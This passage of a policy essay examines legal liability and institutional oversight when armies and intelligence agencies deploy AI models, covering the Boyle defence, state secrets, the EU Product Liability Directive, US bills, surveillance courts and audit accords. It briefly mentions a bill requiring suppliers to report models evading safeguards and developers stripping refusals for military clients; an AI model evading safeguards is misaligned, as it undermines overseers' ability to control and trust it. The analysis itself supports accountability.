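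Under *Boyle*, a supplier loses its defence if it hides a danger it knows about, but not if it fails to look for one. A developer that never tests the retrained version therefore has nothing to warn about and may keep the defence. A legal duty to test would close this gap, because the developer would learn of the danger and have to disclose it to keep the defence. Liability therefore works better alongside a model-based duty than in place of one.

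The defence also covers only the feature that the government chose. If the missile hit the school because the model missed a line in the file, the instructions about refusals would be irrelevant, and the case would look much like the off-the-shelf one. So the defence could block one family's claim but not another's, even if both involved the same version of the model.

### Secret evidence

Even a claim that survives *Boyle* can fail because the evidence is secret. The state secrets privilege lets the US government withhold evidence, even in a suit between private parties, if disclosing it could reasonably be expected to harm national security. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in 1953, in a case brought by the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash. The Court let the Air Force withhold the accident report without any judge reading it. When the report became public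 decades later, the families argued that it described negligence and contained no real secrets.

If a company can't defend itself without secret evidence, the court may dismiss the whole case. In 2010 a federal appeals court voted six to five to dismiss a suit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, for this reason. Five men had accused the company of helping the CIA fly them to secret prisons.

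The parents could test the commercial model on invented files to show that it misses details, which would require no classified documents. But to connect that weakness to the strike, they would need the command's files, the ranking and the officer's decision. The developer of the version without safeguards would need its classified contract to prove the *Boyle* defence. If either side could not use the evidence it needs, the case could end.

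### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) gives suppliers less protection. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older products.

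The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's machines or in the cloud. Its preamble says that suppliers of AI systems should be treated as manufacturers. The preamble doesn't name developers of general-purpose models, but they develop software, and a model inside a targeting system fits the definition of a component. The parents could then sue both the contractor and the developer.

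The directive excludes only nuclear accidents covered by international conventions and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, not defence or national security. The command's contractor can therefore be liable for a defect in an exclusively military system, even though it owes nothing under the AI Act for that system. Contracts and national laws can't limit that liability towards the injured person, so a member state couldn't simply enact its own version of *Boyle*. It might try to rely on the EU treaty's protection for essential security interests, which would probably lead to litigation.

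The directive covers commercial supply and use, so it fits the army itself poorly. Its preamble extends that coverage to products made for publicly funded services, but this description fits a public hospital better than an army in combat.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect, taking foreseeable use into account. A targeting system that misses a line identifying a school is probably defective, although a missile isn't defective merely because it kills people. A developer that had signed a contract for choosing targets would find it hard to argue that nobody should expect a general assistant to do so. A warning in the manual isn't enough to make a defective product safe. The developer also can't reduce what it owes the parents by blaming the officer who didn't open the file, because a third party's contribution doesn't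 lower a manufacturer's liability.

### Mandatory rules and changes after sale

Mandatory safety rules can help either side under the directive. If the parents show that a product broke a rule meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The AI Act's exclusion weakens a claim for damages because it leaves the command's system with no high-risk requirements to break.

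A company escapes liability if it proves that complying with legal requirements caused the defect. A ministry's request in a contract probably wouldn't count as a legal requirement, so a developer that removed its model's refusals to win the sale couldn't use this defense. A statute or binding order might count.

Component manufacturers have a defence closer to the one in *Boyle*. They aren't liable if the defect results from the finished product's design or from its manufacturer's instructions. If the targeting contractor told the developer to remove the refusals, the developer could argue that only the contractor is liable. Unlike the defence in *Boyle*, this one doesn't depend on a warning.

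The directive also covers some changes that the AI Act's rules for models don't, such as a contractor removing a model's refusals using little computing power. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies it or puts it into service commercially, counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. Removing refusals could easily meet both conditions.

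Whoever modifies the model can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part they didn't change. That would leave the original developer responsible when the model misses details in long files. A developer that retrains its own model can't argue that the defect arose only after the first sale.

### Bills in Congress

The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules to keep AI safe, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported. Experts doubt that current US law covers AI agents that act on their own. Several proposals would make such suits easier:

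- **The AI LEAD Act.** The U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* would let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn and other faults. A deployer that substantially modifies a system or intentionally misuses it would count as a developer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.
- **A bill on hacking by AI agents.** Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to make developers and operators liable in civil and criminal law when agents hack other computers (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
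- **The CLAIM Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

A law that makes deployers liable doesn't bind a federal agency unless Congress also clearly waives the government's immunity, so the provisions on developers matter more to victims of exempt deployers. A claim under a federal statute might avoid the *Boyle* defence, which rests on a conflict between state law and federal interests. A company would probably argue that Congress never meant to remove the defence, so a bill should say expressly whether it applies. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

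### When victims don't know that a model was used

Hencely could sue because he knew who had hurt him and had an army report that blamed Fluor. The parents of the children at the school could not tell from the explosion what software was behind it. Even if the army admitted that it had used AI, they might not learn which company had made it. A court can order a defendant to hand over documents, but the parents would first have to find the right defendant and make a plausible case against it.

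The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues that "victims can't prove what they can't see" and proposes strict liability for developers whose most powerful systems cause catastrophic harm. Under strict liability, the parents would not have to prove what went wrong inside the developer's laboratory, but they would still need to find out whose model to investigate. One missile strike also might not count as catastrophic harm.

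The EU directive has a similar limit. If a company withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume a defect. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the command's logs may never have left the army's network. Judges must also weigh confidentiality, so they might not order a developer to disclose classified material. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when proof is excessively difficult, "in particular" because of technical complexity. Parents could argue that secrecy also makes proof excessively difficult, but they would still have to show that a defect or a causal link was likely.

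Claims are also subject to time limits. An injured person has three years to sue, starting only when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. However, the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market. If the army declassified the file after twelve years, the parents would learn of their claim too late.

People whom an intelligence agency ranks wrongly are even worse off, because they may never notice the harm and the directive doesn't compensate for discrimination or loss of privacy alone. Other laws may compensate them, but only if they find out about the harm.

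Secrecy makes compensation less likely and gives developers less incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a death costs a developer $10 million if the family wins in court, but only one family in twenty discovers the model's role and wins. The developer's expected cost is $500,000 per death, so on financial grounds alone it wouldn't spend $1 million to prevent one.

Liability is more useful when an exempt deployer uses the same model as customers who can be sued or whose patients can sue. If a hospital's system misses a symptom, the patient has medical records, a visible injury and a hospital that can identify its supplier. A developer that fixes the weakness to avoid such claims also fixes it for the military command. This doesn't help with faults found only in a military version, because no patient will encounter them.

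## Who can check an exempt deployer?

When AI law exempts an intelligence agency or army, no AI regulator can inspect how it uses a model. Inspectors, legislators and judges sometimes can, but governments created most of these oversight bodies to check spending, privacy or the legality of surveillance. Few can both examine a system and stop its use.

| Body | What it can see | When it acts | What it can stop |
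|---|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general | Files, staff and contractors, including secret programmes | Usually after use | Nothing directly; they recommend changes |
| Committees of the US Congress | Secret briefings and reports, mostly what agencies give them | Usually after use | A whole programme, if Congress cuts its money or changes the law |
| US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | The rules and compliance reports that the government submits | Before surveillance starts, then at renewal | Surveillance and searches under the foreign intelligence statute |
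| UK judicial commissioners | The case for a warrant; in later inspections, the agency's records | Before and after use | A warrant |
| Dutch review bodies | Ministers' permissions and the agencies' own systems | Before, during and after use | New surveillance, and some operations already under way |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Secret counterterrorism records | Mostly after use | Nothing |

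The military command in the running example has the weakest outside checks, because none of these bodies approves its targets. The judges who must approve surveillance in advance decide whether it is lawful, but even they do not assess whether the model works.

### An audit at Homeland Security

In January 2025 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security published an audit of the department's AI. The department had written AI policies and appointed a chief AI officer, but it needed to do more to make sure its AI complied with privacy and civil rights rules. The department accepted the recommendations, but its immigration officers later began using the face-matching app Mobile Fortify before the app's impact assessment was finished. The inspector general had identified the right problem but had no power to order the department to wait for the assessment.

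The defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence can each block an inspector's inquiry into secret work by citing national security, although they must explain the decision to Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors. Donald Trump removed about 17 in January 2025, including the defence department's. A judge later ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone.

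### A secret ruling on search tools

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges hear the government's requests in secret, provides the best recent evidence that a check can work on software like the intelligence agency's. Section 702 of the foreign intelligence statute let agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person, but the court first had to approve the rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the court could approve the rules for up to a year or order the government to fix them.

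The court sometimes refuses approval. In February 2025 it rejected a plan for collecting intelligence on drug trafficking, then approved a new one seven weeks later, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

On 17 March 2026 the court ruled on filtering tools that analysts use to narrow search results. The FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency had reportedly used such tools to find Americans' messages without following the rules for searches about Americans. The court ordered the agencies to "re-engineer" the tools, according to government talking points described by The American Prospect (2026). The ruling bars the agencies from using filters to pick out the messages of particular people who contact foreigners, according to press reports relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation.

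The tools may not use AI, but the legal question applies directly to the agency in the running example. If its system ranks a million intercepted messages and puts an American's message at the top, the agency has arguably searched for that message even though no analyst typed a name. The agency could describe the ranking as a way of sorting the results, but judging by the March ruling, the court may not accept that description.

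The court acted late, however. The Justice Department had already shut down one FBI filtering tool, and the bureau then used a similar one. The Brennan Center, a law institute that favours tighter limits on surveillance, points out that nobody audited the searches made with the earlier tool, so nobody knows how many broke the rules. The court depends on what the government tells it, so it can't easily rule on a tool it doesn't know about.

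### What legislators can read but not publish

The public usually has to wait months to read the court's opinions. Officials must release major ones within 180 days, after removing secret material. ODNI (2025) released an opinion from 18 March 2025 178 days later, on 12 September.

That delay mattered in 2026 because Congress had to decide whether to renew section 702. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asked the administration to publish the March opinion by 15 May, but the administration refused. Senator Ron Wyden, who sits on the committee, could read the opinion but not quote it. Wyden (2026) wrote in a public letter to other senators that the opinion described "serious abuses" and directed them to a classified letter in a secure room.

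Section 702 lapsed nine days later, on 12 June. One member of Congress had announced a vote against renewal after reading the opinion, so access to secret evidence can change votes. But the surveillance did not end immediately, because existing orders continue until they expire, reportedly in March 2027. Ending a whole programme is also a crude way for Congress to fix one faulty filter.

### Reviewers in Britain and the Netherlands

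In Britain, a judicial commissioner must approve a minister's warrant to intercept messages before it takes effect, except in urgent cases, when the commissioner reviews it within three working days. Inspectors from the commissioner's office later visit the agencies and examine their records. Because the commissioner checks that the surveillance is necessary and proportionate, an agency might have to explain why it needs AI to choose which messages to read, but it wouldn't necessarily have to show how often the AI chooses wrongly.

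Parliament loosened one of these checks in 2024, partly because the agencies wanted more data to train machine-learning tools. A commissioner can now approve a whole category of datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, and the agency can then add datasets to that category itself.

The Netherlands divides oversight of its intelligence agencies between two bodies. The TIB, a small commission made up mostly of judges, reviews a minister's permission for surveillance before it starts, and its decision is binding. The CTIVD supervises the agencies during and after their operations. It could mostly only advise until July 2024, when a temporary law took effect that lets it stop some cyber operations and order the agencies to destroy the data. The agencies can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. The Dutch system is probably the best model for checking AI,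 because an AI system can change after a judge has approved its use.

### A privacy board with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board should be able to fill some of the gaps in American oversight. It can read secret files across the government and publish reports on whole programmes. But it is meant to have five members, and in April 2026 its only member was Beth Williams, a Republican, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

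Trump dismissed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) in January 2025. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported in May that a judge had ruled two of the dismissals void. Despite the ruling, the board still lacked a quorum that September, according to PCLOB's *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

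Without a quorum, the board can't open or close projects, The Record reports, though staff can continue work that members approved earlier. The board therefore can't begin a new inquiry into how agencies use AI until it has more members. In 2026 the staff published a report supporting the section 702 programme, which Wyden dismissed as a call for "more warrantless spying on Americans".

### Testing by officials with security clearance

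One way to fill these gaps is to have government staff with security clearance test the models. The Trump administration adopted a limited version of this in a June 2026 executive order, which it used to ask developers for access to advanced models a month before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

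Cleared testers could use material a developer will never see, such as real intercepted messages. They could also test the version an agency receives, which may refuse less than the commercial one. But the order focuses mainly on cybersecurity, so the testers may look for hacking skills and never check whether the model overlooks information in the middle of a long file.

The main objection is secrecy. Nolan (2026) reported in August, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, that the government had worked out a voluntary framework for these reviews with the large AI companies and then kept it private. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, published a coalition letter calling for its release. The letter argues that a government mechanism for reviewing models needs public oversight, and that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes its own rules.

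The government can reasonably keep test questions and some of the results secret, because publishing the questions would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But that doesn't justify hiding who runs the tests, which models they cover, or what happens when a model fails.

Another problem is that the government would be testing products it wants to use. Evaluators would have less reason to overlook a fault if they worked in a department that doesn't buy weapons or run spies. They would also need the right to send their results to Congress without permission from the agency that wants the product.

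### The auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

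These auditors could give outsiders their first regular view inside some developers. They could check, for example, whether a company tested the version it sold to an agency as carefully as its commercial model. But the published commitments don't mention classified customers, and the controls focus on stopping models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could check those controls well without learning that an agency uses the model to rank messages.

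The accord also leaves out half of the eight companies that agreed in May to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it, but Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection did not.

Critics can object that a company may ignore a voluntary promise or choose a friendly auditor. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The task force that agreed the dates is also an awkward supervisor, because its chair and one of its vice chairs represent exempt deployers. The chair, Jay Clayton, is the Director of National Intelligence, and the vice chair, Emil Michael, negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon.

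The best defence of the accord is that it can start now, while binding rules are stalled in Congress. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. Congress could later make the audits compulsory. A June draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) already had a subtitle on independent verification.

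### Bans and records in the 2027 defence bill

Congress sets much of the Pentagon's policy in a defence authorisation bill each year. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version for 2027 with a framework for military AI, based largely on a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes its main terms:

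- The military could never use AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.
- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down.
- Systems must keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.
- The Pentagon's testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions.
- A central repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

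The framework would write into law the review process in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can currently change on its own. It would also let investigators look up, after a strike on the school, why the building had ranked so high.

The usual objection to such limits is that they slow decisions down. Vincent (2026) notes in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that defence officials argue the military must use AI to make decisions faster if it is to compete with its opponents. The nuclear ban has little effect on that competition because it covers only one decision, the one where haste is most dangerous. The committee did not oppose military AI in general, since it also told the department to "maximize uses" of it.

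The framework still has gaps. It omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, and it is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills. The Pentagon has also asked Congress to cut the testing office's budget by two-thirds, which could leave too few people to test every system.

The command's ranking system might also fall outside a definition that focuses on weapons. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, propose a definition that would cover it. They would require extra oversight when a system depends on machine learning that brings risks such as misidentifying targets, and when it helps to decide or advise on lethal force, whether or not a human supervises it. They also want AI researchers involved throughout. Secrecy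 makes that difficult, and they warn that military classification can stop researchers from publishing. Researchers could still design the tests in public and let cleared staff run them on secret files.

By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The two chambers still had to agree on a final text, so the committee's framework could change or be dropped. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust guardrails (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

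### Reports to legislators and judges

An intelligence agency can't list every secret system in a public register, but it can report them to people with clearance. *S. 4402* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in April, would require such reports for AI with access to raw data collected under the foreign intelligence statute. The reports would go to the congressional intelligence and judiciary committees and to the presiding judges of the surveillance court and its appeal court.

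The government would have to describe each system's purpose, who developed it, how officials tested it, and how people review its work. It would also have to report any limitations listed in the model's documentation, so if the developer had written that the model misses details in long files, the judges would learn of it. Before giving a new system access to the data, the government would have to notify the same people and explain why the use was legal. The public would get an unclassified version of the main report.

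This would close the gap that the filtering tools exposed, because the court would hear about a tool before analysts used it. Wyden's experience suggests that legislators can do little with secrets they can't publish, but judges can refuse to approve the agency's rules, which makes the bill stronger than an ordinary reporting duty. However, the bill gives nobody a new power to veto a system, and it doesn't cover data that agencies buy from brokers.

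Another bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, would make someone answerable for automated searches. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Lee, the agency would have to record the officer who was the "proximate cause" of each search and the facts that justified it. That works well if an analyst sets up a nightly search for one person, but it is harder to apply to a ranking of every message, because the officer who switched the system on wasn't looking for anyone in particular.

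Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand want suppliers to report too. Under their bill, companies with Pentagon AI contracts of $100 million or more would have to tell the Pentagon about their security practices and past cases of their models evading safeguards or behaving in other worrying ways. They would have 72 hours to report incidents such as the theft of a model's parameters, and seven days to report serious weaknesses.

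The command would then learn about faults the developer found elsewhere, but the bill as Vincent describes it doesn't require the command to report its own failures to the developer. Suppliers may also fear that honest reports will count against them, now that the Pentagon has excluded Anthropic partly because of restrictions the company was open about. Congress could reduce that fear by barring the Pentagon from excluding a supplier solely because of a promptly filed report. It could also require that copies of the reports go to its committees.

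### When the agency has safeguards removed

A contractor or agency that has a model's safeguards removed can end up with a version that nobody has to test. Williams and colleagues would put duties on some companies that modify models, and the EU AI Act already treats some deployers as providers. Applying the same idea to exempt deployers would go further than either, by giving an agency that asked for fewer safeguards the developer's duties for that version.

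When an agency changes a model, its duty could be limited to what the change affects. It would have to repeat the developer's safety tests on the new version, or pay the developer to do it, and give the results to its inspector general. If it can't afford to test a version without safeguards, it has a good reason to keep them. Governments would object that an agency can't do a developer's job because it doesn't have the training data and may not have the engineers, but this limited duty wouldn't require the agency to do the whole job.

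Making the agency comply would be harder, because a fine would only move public money from one part of the government to another. It would be better to make the agency's right to use the modified version depend on the tests, and to let an inspector suspend that right. American inspectors general don't have this power now, but the Dutch CTIVD has something close to it for some operations.

### The intelligence agency under all of these rules

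Suppose the agency in the running example is American and Congress adopts all these proposals. The developer tests its model, an auditor checks the developer's work, and cleared officials test the agency's version on intercepted messages. The agency asks for fewer refusals, so it repeats the safety tests. It then notifies the committees and the surveillance court, which approves its search rules. An officer's name goes on every automated search, and the inspector general can read the logs.

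These rules would probably catch an illegal search for an American's messages. They would be much less likely to catch a message that the system wrongly ranked near the bottom, because no analyst opens it and the logs show nothing unusual.

Suppose the system ranks a million messages a day and analysts read the top 1,000. The rest include 100 that matter, which the model missed because the important line was in the middle of a long file. If an inspector reads 500 of the unread messages at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 100 is about 5%. The inspector would have to read nearly 30,000 to have a 95% chance.

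Cleared testers could do better by planting invented files whose importance they already know and counting how many reach the top. They would have to repeat this whenever the developer or agency changed the model. None of the proposals specifically requires this test, although it would cost little and reveal no real secrets.

Even a good test would miss some of the agency's work. If the agency fed location data from a broker into the same system, Schiff's bill would not require it to report that use, and the surveillance court might never hear of it. If the system wrongly ranked a foreigner abroad as dangerous, that person would have almost no protection, because American rules on searches mainly protect Americans.

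The agency could also pass that person's name to the military command. The command's records would show that the name came from an intelligence report, but not that a model had picked it out. If the agency was the CIA, which is outside the defence department, the inspector who examined the strike would have no automatic right to see the ranking behind it.
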